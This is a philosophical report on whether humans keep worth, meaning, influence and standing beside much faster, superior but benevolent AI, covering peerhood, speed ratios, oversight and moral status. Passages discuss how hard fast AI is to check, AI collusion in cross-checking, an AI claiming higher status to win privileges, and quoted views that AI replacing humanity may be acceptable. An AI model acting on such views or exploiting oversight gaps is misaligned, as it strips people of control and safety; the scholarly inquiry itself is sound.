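# Human Standing and Significance Alongside Much Faster, More Capable AI

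## The question and the terms it needs

Human standing alongside advanced AI is a topic in ethics and political philosophy about what happens to people's place in the world if machines come to think much faster than people and do everything better. Much of the writing on advanced AI is about catastrophe, such as machines killing people or a few people using machines to rule the rest. Work on human standing usually assumes that things go well and considers whether people may still have lost something that matters. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025), the philosopher Harvey Lederman describes fits of dread at the prospect of everyone losing their job, and asks whether automation would bring an irreparable loss of value in human life. Nick Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), had already called such an outcome a "false utopia", a state of affairs that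 people today might judge desirable but in which things essential to human flourishing have been permanently lost.

In one such future, which this report calls the example future, AI systems think 100 times as fast as people and outperform them in every field, from surgery to songwriting. When an AI's decision conflicts with a human's, the AI's prevails. The AI systems also value human happiness for its own sake. With their help, people are presumably healthy, safe and well off, and they spend their days on friends, games, study and travel. Lederman calls a world of this kind post-instrumental, meaning that it needs no human work because machines meet every need better. Most people in it would say they were happy if asked. What, if anything, have they lost?

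### Four senses of significance

The answer depends on what "significance" means. The word covers at least four things, and a change that removes one can leave another unaffected.

The worth of a life is the value it has in itself. Worth is connected to moral status, which is how much a being's interests count, for its own sake, in deciding how to treat it. A life's surroundings do not change its worth. *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (Guy Kahane, 2013) gives pain as a clear example, since a given pain is exactly as bad in a tiny universe as in an infinite one.

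The effect of a life is the difference it makes to the world. A slip of the tongue has less value or disvalue in itself than a headache, but its consequences can make it matter far more. Kahane gives this example in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, which defines a thing's importance within a domain as the difference it makes to the overall value there, compared with the other things in that domain. Ben Jonson was important in Elizabethan drama, but nobody could say how important without knowing about Shakespeare. Had Shakespeare died very young, Jonson would have been far more important, even if his own plays and influence had been the same. So somebody else's work can lower the importance of a life without reducing the good that the life does.

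Meaning in life is what makes a life worth caring about, for the person living it, beyond being pleasant or morally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007, revised 2026) reports wide agreement that meaning comes in degrees and that it differs from happiness. The usual illustration is the experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its users any experiences they liked. A life inside it could be happy, but very few philosophers think it would be meaningful. They agree much less about what meaning consists of. Subjectivist theories hold that a person's own attitudes determine whether her life is meaningful, while other theories hold that she can be wrong about it.

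Social standing is the rank and regard a being receives from those it lives among, and it is the only one of the four that depends on how others see that being.

William Shanks, a British mathematician whom Lederman discusses, shows how much these can differ. In 1873 Shanks calculated π by hand to 707 digits, but he made a mistake at the 527th that left almost 200 digits wrong. He later spent years on a table of the reciprocals of the primes up to 110,000, calculating in the mornings and checking in the afternoons. By the 1940s, about sixty years after his death, a machine could have made the table in a day.

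None of this affects Shanks's worth. His pain was as bad as a better calculator's, and a passer-by had as much reason to pull him out of a river after his error as before it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that one can think some lives less meaningful than others, even in a sense less important, and still think that people have equal moral standing. Equal standing follows from a rule that counts each person as one, and also from the Kantian view that dignity rests on the capacity to decide for oneself.

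The wrong digits in Shanks's table were no use to anybody, and machines took over most of what the table might still have done for mathematics. They could not undo any effect it had already had. But its importance fell even though none of his figures changed, just as Jonson's importance would have risen without Shakespeare.

It is harder to say whether the work gave Shanks's life meaning. Philosophers commonly count discovery and learning among the things that make a life meaningful, so his years of care over exact truths seem like a fair candidate. A less friendly observer might think of Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must roll a stone up a hill for eternity. Lederman feels sad about Shanks, but does not grieve for the loss of calculation by hand. Standing depends on what other people believe, so as long as nobody noticed the mistake, Shanks could have the respect of every mathematician in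 Britain for all 707 digits, including the wrong ones.

If a second Shanks lived in the example future, the AI would finish his table before he began calculating, so his sums would make no difference to mathematics. He might still love his mornings of calculation, and his neighbours might admire his patience, though neither they nor the AIs would consult him on an important decision. His worth would be unchanged, unless the mere presence of greater minds can lower it. Anyone who says his life has lost its significance therefore needs to specify which kind of significance they mean.

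### Being less able and being ruled

The AI in the example future is a superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect far ahead of the best human minds in almost every field, including science, general wisdom and social skill. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, does not qualify because it could only play chess. The scientific community can do things that no single scientist can, but it does not qualify either, because it is too loosely connected to count as one intellect and nobody can hold a conversation with it.

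Speed is separate from quality of thought. The speed ratio is the number of hours of human-equivalent thinking a machine does in one hour of clock time. At a ratio of 100, a machine does a year of human-equivalent thinking in less than four days. A machine could in principle be that fast and still think no better than an ordinary person. In the example future, machines think both faster and better than people.

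The AI's concern for people is independent of its intelligence. A terminal goal is something an agent values for its own sake. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls such goals final and contrasts them with instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help with something else. He defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A highly intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Intelligence therefore neither guarantees kindness nor rules it out. Bostrom adds that the thesis does not make it easy to build in a goal that respects human beings, and the example future assumes that somebody managed it. The AI's goal in that future is happiness, which is different from meaning, so it could achieve its goal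 completely and still leave its people short of meaning.

A peer is someone with whom one can reason, work and settle disputes on terms that neither side dictates. Peers need not be equally good at anything in particular, but there may be a limit to how unequal they can be. *Hume on Resentment* discusses a passage in which the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures living among human beings but so much weaker, in body and mind, that they could not resist anything done to them. Hume thought that people's dealings with such creatures could not be called society, because society requires a degree of equality. He imagined human beings as the stronger party, but in the example future they are the weaker one.

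Subordination is a lasting relation in which one party's decisions prevail over the other's. The political philosopher Niko Kolodny has built a theory of equality around it. According to a review of his book *The Pecking Order* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews (2024), Kolodny holds that people have claims against being subordinate to others in a social hierarchy, and that such a hierarchy consists of asymmetries in power, authority or regard. Someone can have more authority than others but less regard, as when an official whom everybody despises decides who gets a permit. Domination is a related but distinct idea. A person is dominated if she is subject to a power that could interfere in her choices at will, even if it never does.

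Being less able than someone does not make a person subordinate to them or dominated by them. A patient knows far less medicine than her surgeon and can still refuse the operation, while a clever civil servant may spend a whole career taking orders from a dull minister. Even so, many people are inclined to link lesser ability with subordination. Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, describes this inclination well: if AI is smarter and more capable, it can seem merely selfish for humans to stand in its way. Stewart resists by arguing that only creatures with a central nervous system can feel pain, joy and love, that only they can therefore fully appreciate what their actions do to others, and that this is what qualifies someone to lead. The argument depends on the risky assumption that machines will never feel anything. A simpler reply is that, whether or not machines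 can feel, skill at a task does not by itself give anyone the right to command those who are worse at it, as the surgeon example shows.

In the example future, AI is more capable than people and also has the final say. It helps to imagine the same AI as only an adviser, which people may ignore. Complaints about the future that would still apply are about being outclassed, and the rest are about being ruled.

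### From Butler's letter to the present

The English writer Samuel Butler merged these two complaints in 1863. In *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, signed "Cellarius", he argued that people were breeding machines, with usefulness to human beings playing the part that natural selection plays among animals. The machines were improving much faster than any animal had, and he believed humanity was making its own successor. In time, he wrote, people would find themselves "the inferior race", lower in power and even in self-control, and would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

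Butler expected the arrangement to be comfortable. He argued that people generally treat their horses and dogs with great kindness, and that humanity would probably be better off under the machines' "beneficent rule" than in its present wild state. He then called for war to the death against every machine. If anyone replied that this was impossible, he wrote, that only proved the servitude had begun. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant any of this. But the letter already contains the puzzle, since Butler objects to people becoming domestic animals even though he grants that they would probably live better that way.

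Butler's reason for expecting kindness does not apply to the example future. His machines needed people to build, feed and repair them, so their kindness was instrumental. Butler saw that this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce without help. In a post-instrumental world they can, and the AI's terminal goal is its only reason to treat people well.

In a more recent version of the fear, quoted by Lederman, Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, worries that even a gentle superintelligence would be "as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches". This goes further than Butler's comparison with the horse, because a horse has at least some idea of what its rider wants. Lederman claims no more than a small place in "a little backwater of human thought", but can still follow enough of other people's science and art to feel part of a joint effort, and expects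 to lose that feeling in a future whose great projects are beyond human understanding.

Some of the ability the example future assumes already exists. Stewart wrote in 2024 that AI had for years been better than people at data analysis, chess, Go and a range of medical diagnostics. By then it was also better than most people at reading, writing and translation, and people routinely used it to do research and write software, often faster and better than most of them could have alone. Robots were getting steadily better at walking over rough ground and handling objects. The example future goes further by assuming that AI is better than people in every field at once.

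### The order of the tests

It makes sense to judge a described future first on peerhood, which is whether people and far faster machines can still settle things on terms that neither side dictates. If they can, neither side controls the other, and much of the rest of the assessment is unnecessary. If they cannot, the next thing to check is worth, which is how much people's interests count. A future that lowered people's worth would be a good deal worse than one that only left them without useful work. After worth comes effort, which is whether anything people do still matters when a machine would do it better.

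Those tests depend mainly on the AI's speed and ability. The question of who has the final say raises two more, which are easy to confuse. The first is control of the future, meaning whether the choices of humanity as a whole still shape what happens. The second is freedom from a master, which concerns each person's position now. If a people freely voted to hand all power to an AI, they would have shaped their own future but would still have a master. The AI's care for human happiness belongs at the end of the inquiry, because a judge must know what is missing from these lives before estimating how much of it kindness could restore.

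## Can people and much faster machines deal with each other as peers?

In the example future, the AI has the final say, so people are not its peers when they disagree. A more useful question is whether the gap in speed and ability would rule out peerhood even if the AI did not have the final say. If it would, no change in who holds power could make people and AI systems peers.

### What a speed ratio means in practice

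Machine time is clock time multiplied by the speed ratio. At a ratio of 100, a person who pauses for five seconds before answering gives the machine a little over eight minutes to think. A night's sleep becomes about a month, and a year becomes a century. At 10,000, the same pause lasts about 14 hours and a day lasts about 27 years. If someone talks at 150 words a minute, a machine at a ratio of 100 would hear one word every 40 seconds, and a machine at 10,000 would hear roughly one an hour.

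Bostrom calls a system that can do what a human mind does, only much faster, a speed superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, explains how he distinguishes this from a collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage from the book in which Bostrom imagines a mind running at 10,000 times human speed. It could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, it could watch the cup fall for what felt like several hours, and meanwhile order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. A cup takes just under half a second to fall a metre, so the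 wait would actually feel closer to an hour and a quarter. At a ratio of 100 it would feel like 45 seconds, so people in the example future would seem very slow to the AI, but not frozen.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch uses a far larger ratio in *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*. Critch describes showing people a slow-motion video of a crowd and asking them to imagine AI that acts 10 million times faster than they do. One year for humanity would be 10 million years for the AI, and people would seem like plants or rocks to it. A commenter traces the figure to the clock rate of a microprocessor, about a billion cycles a second, divided by the rate at which a brain cell can fire, about a hundred times a second. This compares components, and a computer needs a great many cycles to produce anything like a thought. Another commenter doubts the 10 million but finds 100 quite plausible,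 and thinks most of the argument holds at that speed. A third suggests imagining a war in which one side gets only four days a year.

The most detailed account of a society with unequal speeds is *The Age of Em*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2016). Its main inhabitants are "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. An em thinks as the original person did, but it can run at different speeds, and anyone with the hardware can copy it. Hanson expects a typical em to run at 1,000 times human speed. He expects speeds to cluster at standard levels about a factor of eight apart, because minds that often talk to each other do better at the same speed, and he thinks these levels would turn into social classes with the fast at the top. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, notes that some ems would live whole lifetimes while others were starting a single thought. Hanson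 expects ordinary humans to live comfortably on the margins, as "objects of em gratitude, but not respect".

### How fast AI systems are now

The answer depends on what is timed. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), a paper from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, compared human workers and AI agents on the same tasks. On tasks both completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast.

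AI systems produce text much faster than that. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol can generate up to 750 tokens a second in its fastest mode, up to 14 times its standard speed. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so this is about 34,000 words a minute, more than 200 times the rate of ordinary speech. A person would need about two minutes to read what the model writes in one second. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) reports a speed of more than 1,000 tokens a second. Speeds are also rising quickly. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) reports that the November result of 848 was up from 596 on the same hardware about a month earlier.

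Writing speed can overstate the speed ratio, because a model may write thousands of words of reasoning to reach a conclusion that a person reaches in a moment, and an agent also has to wait for programs to run and web pages to load. The figure of 8.5 is a closer measure of the ratio, though it dates from 2025 and today's agents are probably faster. A ratio of 100 across whole tasks would be well above what that study found, but it no longer seems a far-fetched assumption.

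### Understanding

Peerhood, as defined earlier, has three requirements. People who reason together must understand each other, people who work together must each have something to contribute, and people who settle disputes on fair terms must be able to hold each other to account.

Hofstadter's remark about cockroaches expresses a fear that people might be unable to understand AI. He made it in a 2023 interview, transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*. He guessed that GPT-4 might take a second to do a task that took him an hour, which would make it 3,600 times as fast. From the systems' speed and knowledge, he quickly inferred that they might soon be far more intelligent than people, who would then be a very small phenomenon next to something they could not comprehend. He thought he might accept such a change if it took hundreds of years, but he was terrified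 that it seemed to be taking only a few.

An obvious reply is that people, unlike cockroaches, can ask questions. A machine that understood them could explain itself in terms they could follow, as a doctor explains a diagnosis to a patient who could never have made it. If the machine is merely fast, a person could follow each of its thoughts given time, but there would be too many to follow them all. If it thinks 100 times as fast as a person, retracing one year of its reasoning would take a person a century, so people would have to rely on summaries, and the machine would decide what went into them.

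People rely on summaries of one another as well. In *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016), the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence argues that people compute far more than they can communicate, and that much of their intelligence therefore stays in their heads. Computers can pass on their results about as fast as they produce them. Two colleagues who have shared an office for twenty years know only a small part of each other's thinking, yet they are still peers. Being peers therefore cannot require complete mutual understanding, because no two people have it.

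Colleagues are about equally hard for each other to read, though. In a blog post, *Fast Em Bosses*, Hanson predicts that when ems of different speeds meet, the slower one will be easier to read and the faster one harder. That seems right for people and machines too. In the five seconds a person has to study a machine during a pause, a machine at a speed ratio of 100 has about eight minutes to study the person's face.

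The machine's greater ability adds a problem that more time would not solve, because some of its ideas may not fit into any explanation a person can follow. Even when an explanation succeeds, it goes mostly in one direction. Peers can correct each other's reasoning, but a patient who understands her diagnosis can rarely improve on it, although she can correct the doctor about where it hurts. So the reply answers much of the fear of being a cockroach, but it leaves people as well-informed patients, which is much better but still falls short of being colleagues.

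### Contribution

Economists use the idea of comparative advantage to explain how two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making every product. The gains depend on what each party gives up to make a product. Commenters on Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Amputation of Destiny* usefully debate whether this applies to AI. The essay is about Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent machines called Minds run a society of mostly happy humans. One commenter, who credits the idea to Adam Smith (David Ricardo usually gets the credit), expects comparative advantage to give a very advanced AI a reason to keep people around. Another replies with an example about widgets and gadgets.

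In the example, a Mind can make either 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, and a human can make either one widget or one gadget. The Mind is far better at making both, but it gives up two gadgets for every widget it makes, while the human gives up only one. Suppose the human makes a widget and sells it to the Mind for one and a half gadgets. She now has half a gadget more than she could have made herself, and the Mind has given up half a gadget less than if it had made the widget itself. Both would still gain if the Mind were a million times more productive, as long as the two still gave up different numbers of gadgets to make a widget.

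This argument assumes that the human exists either way. The second commenter points out that people and Minds may draw on the same resources, so the matter and energy supporting a human could support another Mind instead. A Mind that divides its year equally between widgets and gadgets makes 500 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. Adding a human raises the total to 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets, but adding a second Mind raises it to 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets. In Ricardo's classic example, England gains by trading with a more productive Portugal, but no one can replace England with a second Portugal.

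Comparative advantage therefore helps decide who should do which job, but it does not guarantee that a job will pay enough to live on. The Mind will never pay more than two gadgets for a widget, since it could make one itself by giving up two gadgets. If the land and energy the human needs for a year are worth more than two gadgets to the Mind, she cannot afford them from her earnings.

Hanson reaches a similar conclusion about ems. He expects competition to push most of their wages down to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting and running their hardware, and he expects humans to be unable to earn wages. Humans might live as retired people do now, on their share of a fast-growing stock of wealth. They lose their jobs because thinking has become cheap and easy to copy, not because ems are more intelligent and not mainly because ems are faster. Ems think much as humans do, and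 running an em twice as fast costs about twice as much, so an hour's worth of thinking costs about the same at any speed.

In the example future, the AI cares about people, so it would not take their food and land to run more machines, but this does not make their work useful to it. The AI could invent jobs for them, but Yudkowsky scorns "cute little roles that any Mind could do better in a flash", and it is hard to see such a role as one partner's share of a joint project. People could still contribute to decisions about their own lives by saying what they want. How useful that is to the AI depends on how well it could have predicted what they would say.

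### Accounting

Holding someone to account involves finding out what they did and making them answer for it. Speed makes this hard to do while events are happening. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, gives the example of a trading algorithm that can wipe a trillion dollars from markets in minutes. No human supervisor could have approved those trades one by one. People could examine them afterwards, but this was slow. The study Chesterman cites on the "flash crash" of 2010 came out in 2017.

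Machines may leave much better evidence of their state of mind than people do. Hanson estimates that ems could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five minutes of their own time, and suggests that courts could use these copies to establish what an em had known and intended. For an em running 100 times faster than a human, that would mean a copy at least every three seconds of human time.

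There would be too few people to read the records. Checking already takes a lot of time. PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* reports that, in the Carnegie Mellon and Stanford study, automation could slow human work by 17.7% once people had verified the results. If checking a piece of work takes a tenth as long as doing it, one person can check ten hours' worth of human work in an hour. A machine working 100 times as fast as a person produces a hundred hours' worth in that time, so ten people would have to check full time to keep up with it.

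People would not need to check everything a much faster machine did. Tax offices audit only a small share of returns, and a machine that could not tell which decisions people would examine would have a reason to take care over all of them. Some results, such as the combination to a safe, are also far easier to check than to find. People could use one AI to check another if they had good reason to believe the two were not cooperating. Ems (brain emulations) would have a neater method. Two ems could put copies of themselves into a sealed computer, where one copy would tell the other everything it knew, and only a yes or no would come out. A person without such a copy could not use this method.

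An AI's greater ability makes its decisions harder for people to check, even when they have plenty of time. When a patient dies on the operating table, a court can ask other surgeons whether the operation was reasonable. If the surgeon is a superintelligence, people can see that the result was bad, but no human expert can say whether there was a better option. People could still catch it lying or breaking a promise, because noticing that somebody has failed to do what they said takes no special skill.

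The people who do the checking also need some way to act on what they find, and a late check does little good if nobody can undo the damage. Hume's weak creatures might have kept perfect records of everything that people did to them, but they still could not make their resentment felt. Penalties designed for human beings may not work on machines. Chesterman notes that if a self-driving car were a legal person, ordering it to pay damages would be an empty formality, since it might own nothing. He prefers to hold the human makers and users responsible, which makes sense while they are still in charge.

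### Waiting, slowing down and sparing a copy

Speed alone need not prevent any of this. A fast machine can do something else while it waits for an answer, or it can slow down. In *Fast Em Bosses*, Hanson expects ems that often talk to humans to run at near-human speed. The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so a copy at human speed would need about a hundredth of the hardware of one running 100 times as fast. Running such a copy for a long conversation would therefore cost very little. Hanson adds that a slow em could temporarily move to faster hardware, though people could do something similar only through some form of enhancement.

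Physical processes also limit how fast a machine can act. A commenter on *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps* notes that the energy needed to speed up a movement grows with the square of the velocity, so making a drone fly 100 times as fast would take at least 10,000 times the energy. Concrete takes time to set, and patients in a drug trial take time to respond to the drug. An AI in charge of building a hospital would spend most of the project waiting, and people could use that time to think about the plans.

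Negotiation is harder to make fair. Hanson argues that the more important a negotiation or argument is, the more a party gains from having a faster mind than the other side. A machine could send a slow and courteous copy to the meeting while fast copies advised it between sentences. Human law protects slower parties with notice periods, adjournments and cooling-off periods, and similar rules might work here, as long as the machine could not opt out of them. If the machine waits only as a favour, it still controls the pace, which is one of the terms of the negotiation. Waiting also does more harm when everything else moves fast. Hanson expects the em economy to double every few weeks, so a committee that took three months over a decision might find the world radically changed.

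People already deal with others who act at very different speeds. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a shop. An employee can step in at once, but the company may have spent months or years deciding how its staff should respond to theft. A government department can take a year to answer a letter that took ten minutes to write, yet the department still has more power than the letter-writer, so speed alone does not determine which side has authority over the other. Parents and small children are a less reassuring example. They get on well despite a large gap, but they differ mainly in ability rather than speed, the parents have the last word, and the two become equals only because the child grows up.

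### Which gap does the damage

Two imaginary machines help separate the effects of speed and ability. One thinks 100 times as fast as people but no better than an ordinary person, and the other thinks at normal human speed but far better than anyone alive.

Dealing with the fast, ordinary machine would be tiring. If a person met it every Monday, it would have almost two years to think between meetings, so it would always be better prepared, and it would have read everything. But it would still have ordinary blind spots and make ordinary mistakes, which the person could notice and point out. With binding rules about pace, the two could probably be peers on most questions, even if the machine's cheap labour had taken the person's job.

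The slow, brilliant machine would need no such rules. It could take part in a meeting at the same pace as everyone else and answer every question. But the people in the room would often be unable to tell whether its arguments were sound or only persuasive, and another ten years of study might not help.

Speed and quality of intelligence are not completely separate. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) finds it hard to connect speed as such with any advance in intelligence, and Bostrom, writing for Edge, suggests that better architecture and learning methods may matter more than processing power. But extra time can improve quality somewhat. Xiaomi promotes its fast model partly by saying that it can try dozens of lines of reasoning in the time one answer used to take. A commenter on the Hofstadter interview recalls, without being able to find the source, Kurt Vonnegut saying that writers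 can sound intelligent because they have the advantage of time. Anyone with eight minutes to prepare each remark would seem impressive, but even eight years would be much less likely to turn an ordinary physicist into Einstein.

The AI in the example future is fast and brilliant. Even if it did not have the final say, it would need no human labour, and people could seldom correct its reasoning or judge its harder decisions. Rules about pace would not change that. People could still deal with it as peers on a narrower range of matters, mainly what they want for themselves and whether it has kept its word, if they had some way to hold it to account when it broke its word.

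## Would the existence of superior minds make human lives count for less?

A patient who could never do her surgeon's job still matters as much as he does. It is less clear that people in the example future would matter as much as the AI. A greater mind might have a higher moral status than people, so that its interests would outweigh theirs in a conflict. Even if their interests never conflicted, human lives would become a smaller part of what is valuable in the universe, which might make them less significant.

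### Is there a moral status above that of a person?

Most people think a human has a higher moral status than a sheep. If this is because humans think better than sheep, a machine that thinks better than humans might have a higher moral status than humans. The philosopher Allen Buchanan resisted this inference in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He was writing about people enhanced by genetic or cybernetic technology, but his reasoning applies to any superior mind.

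Buchanan treats personhood as a threshold. David DeGrazia's *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status* (2012), a reply to Buchanan and other commentators, describes the property needed to cross it as accountability for reasons. A person can answer for what she does and can ask others to answer for what they do. Buchanan thinks that once a being can do this, doing it better adds nothing to its status. The voting age works similarly, since a ninety-year-old gets one vote, the same as an eighteen-year-old. On this view, a machine that reasoned far better than any human would be a very capable person, but would count for no more than other persons do.

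This view has the great advantage of explaining why people are equal even though some reason much better than others. Almost nobody thinks a hospital should care more about saving a chess champion than about saving a porter. If status rose steadily with ability, it would be hard to avoid concluding that the hospital should favor the champion.

Human equality does not settle the matter, though. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, borrows Thomas Douglas's distinction between strong and weak thresholds. Beyond a strong threshold, no improvement affects moral status, while beyond a weak one, moderate improvements make no difference but very large ones might. Agar's example is a language school that sorts its students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. Students in the intermediate class vary in ability and still belong in the same class, but one who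 improved enough would move up. All human beings might belong in the equivalent of the intermediate class. They would then be truly equal in status, but we could not infer from this anything about the status of a being far outside the human range.

In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, Jeff McMahan (2009) imagines "supra-persons", whose mental capacities exceed human ones by more than human capacities exceed those of the highest animals. He observes that hardly anyone believes people are literally inviolable. Most would accept killing one innocent person if that were the only way to save a large enough number of others from murder. If that number is about a thousand, McMahan finds it plausible that saving 950 or even 900 supra-persons would justify killing one ordinary person, and that killing one supra-person might require saving 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people.

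McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about mere improvement. People's higher standing does not come from having more of something that animals also have, and he doubts that having more of the human capacities would put anyone above people. But enough improvement might produce a new kind of capacity, as seems to have happened when self-consciousness evolved. He suggests, for example, a being that could experience other people's mental states directly while reflecting on them from its own point of view. He admits that such speculations prove nothing, but he finds it "too congenial to be true" that there should be exactly one threshold, with all animals below it and all of us above.

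That suspicion is fair, but it does not show that the convenient answer is false. McMahan's example of a new capacity is also not entirely convincing. A being that shared other people's feelings directly might well be kinder and wiser than anyone alive, but among humans, a very empathetic nurse does not have a higher status than a rather cold one.

Agar goes further than McMahan and argues that higher statuses probably exist. Rocks have zero status, sheep have some, and persons have more. There is no upper limit to practical reasoning, so it would be surprising if all the possible steps fell within the small range that people know about. Agar thinks we should expect to be unable to describe the next step, because anyone who fully understood the capacity that defined it would already have that capacity. He compares his argument to the case for intelligent life elsewhere in the universe, which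 starts from one known example, while his starts from three.

A rock, a sheep and a person are only three examples, and they do not form much of a series. A sheep differs from a rock because things can go well or badly for it, and a person differs from a sheep because she can also give and demand reasons. We can infer little from these two differences about whether there is a third.

Agar also suggests that people should defer to sincere beings who understand these things better. He defers to mathematicians when they tell him that 0.999 recurring equals 1, although it still seems absurd to him. But a teacher can show a doubtful student the proof, and mathematicians gain no privileges if he believes it. An AI that reported its own higher status could gain privileges if people believed it, and they could not check its claim.

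The AI in the example future is assumed only to be faster than people and better at everything. On Buchanan's view, that does not give it a higher status, and McMahan would probably agree unless the AI's ability came with a new kind of capacity. Whether it would is an open question.

### Would a higher status for them mean a lower one for us?

Even if the AI did have a higher status, it would not follow that people had lost any. In McMahan's example, killing one person is justified only if it saves a thousand ordinary people, and that number stays the same once supra-persons exist. People's standing changes only in comparison with the supra-persons. They keep all the protection they had against being killed for one another's sake, and they remain as far above animals as before.

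Agar fears something worse, that beings of higher status than people might be entitled to kill them for the sake of large benefits. People may sometimes kill one person to prevent a disaster, but they may not kill her merely to bring large benefits to others, for example in a fatal medical experiment. Agar considers two explanations for this protection. She may have it because she is capable of practical reason, in which case she would keep it whoever else existed. Or she may have it because nobody involved has a higher status than she does, in which case she would lose it if higher beings arrived. Agar favours the second explanation because it fits how people treat everything of lower status than themselves. They feed carrots to rabbits and carry out lethal experiments on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. He concludes that it would be wrong to risk creating higher beings.

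Veterinary research is a problem for this explanation. People who accept lethal experiments on dogs to help human patients generally also accept them to help other dogs, even though no being with a higher status than a dog stands to benefit. If dogs were protected whenever they had the highest status of those involved, experiments that help dogs should seem much worse than ones that help people, and they do not. So the permission, if there is one, seems to depend on what a dog is and not on who ranks above it. By the same reasoning, people's protection seems to depend on what people are, and they would still be capable of practical reason in a world with greater minds.

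### Stronger claims without a higher status

One being can have a stronger claim than another without having a higher status. A doctor with a single dose of a drug may give it to a patient who would gain thirty years of life rather than to one who would gain a week. The second patient loses out, but the doctor has not treated him as an inferior.

Digital minds might be like the first patient in almost every case. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary", and one with superhuman moral status a "super-patient". The super-beneficiary is based on Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains so much from everyone else's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require all of those sacrifices. Nozick meant it as an objection to utilitarianism,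 but Shulman and Bostrom think engineers may one day be able to build one.

They describe nine ways this could happen. The simplest is that digital minds might need little energy to run. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds running for a year, the same energy would support 120 times as much life. Speed also matters. A faster mind would not necessarily get more experience from each unit of energy, but a conscious machine that fitted a century of experience into each year could benefit from far more energy than any human could use.

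Digital minds might also feel more pleasure than people can. Shulman and Bostrom give an evolutionary reason to think that human pleasures are weak compared with human pains. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all its future offspring, while a single meal matters far less, so natural selection favored intense pain from burns more strongly than intense pleasure from eating. A designer of digital minds would not be bound by this history and could make their pleasures as intense as the worst pains.

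Humans could fare badly in a conflict with digital minds over resources. If digital minds already exist and nobody needs human labour, simple utilitarianism implies that people should hand over everything and die out. Most people are not simple utilitarians, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that ordinary principles also lead to problems. If a government pays every citizen the same basic income and digital citizens can copy themselves, the payment would soon fall below what a human needs to live on. If the government instead spent the money wherever it did most good, it would have to fund a year of life for a digital mind over a day for a human.

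An online response, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, argues that Shulman and Bostrom fail to distinguish one mind that outweighs a person from many minds that do so only together. The difference matters here. When many needy people arrive in a country, its existing residents may have to make do with less, but each of them counts just as much as before. Fast copying of digital minds is likewise a serious problem for public finance, but it doesn't threaten anyone's worth. A single mind whose interests were a million times as strong as a person's would be more disturbing, though even then a human pain would count as much as an equal pain in the machine.

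Shulman and Bostrom think a compromise could serve both sides very well. Giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% of all resources and human beings 0.01% would be about 99.99% as good by utilitarian standards as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. By ordinary human standards, they suggest, it might be more than 90% as good as giving everything to people, because digital minds would make the total so large. If the world became a million times richer, for instance, 0.01% of its wealth would be a hundred times what all of humanity has now. But the bargain could be hard to keep, because the people it protected would be heavily outnumbered.

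These claims arise only if the AI has interests. Many philosophers think that having interests requires consciousness, though some, such as Shelly Kagan, allow that an unconscious agent might have moral status. The description of the example future doesn't settle whether its AI feels anything. If the AI has no feelings but its goals still count as interests, then its strongest interest is that people should be happy, and giving that interest enormous weight would usually favour people.

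### The worthy successor

Some people go further, seeing AI as a worthy successor and not greatly minding if it replaced humanity. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), has asked listeners whether it would be so bad if AI systems took over and killed everyone. He thinks it is "really kind of arrogant" to expect the human form to last for ever. According to the *New York Times*, the Google co-founder Larry Page once described to Elon Musk a future in which many kinds of intelligence would compete and the best would win. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist".

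Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares quote Sutton and Page in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want humanity to build minds greater than its own one day, and they say they care about minds in general, including ones that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours. But they think killing everyone alive would be a grotesque tragedy whatever came next. They also doubt that anything good would come next, because a superintelligence might not be conscious and, even if it were, might not want to fill the universe with flourishing minds.

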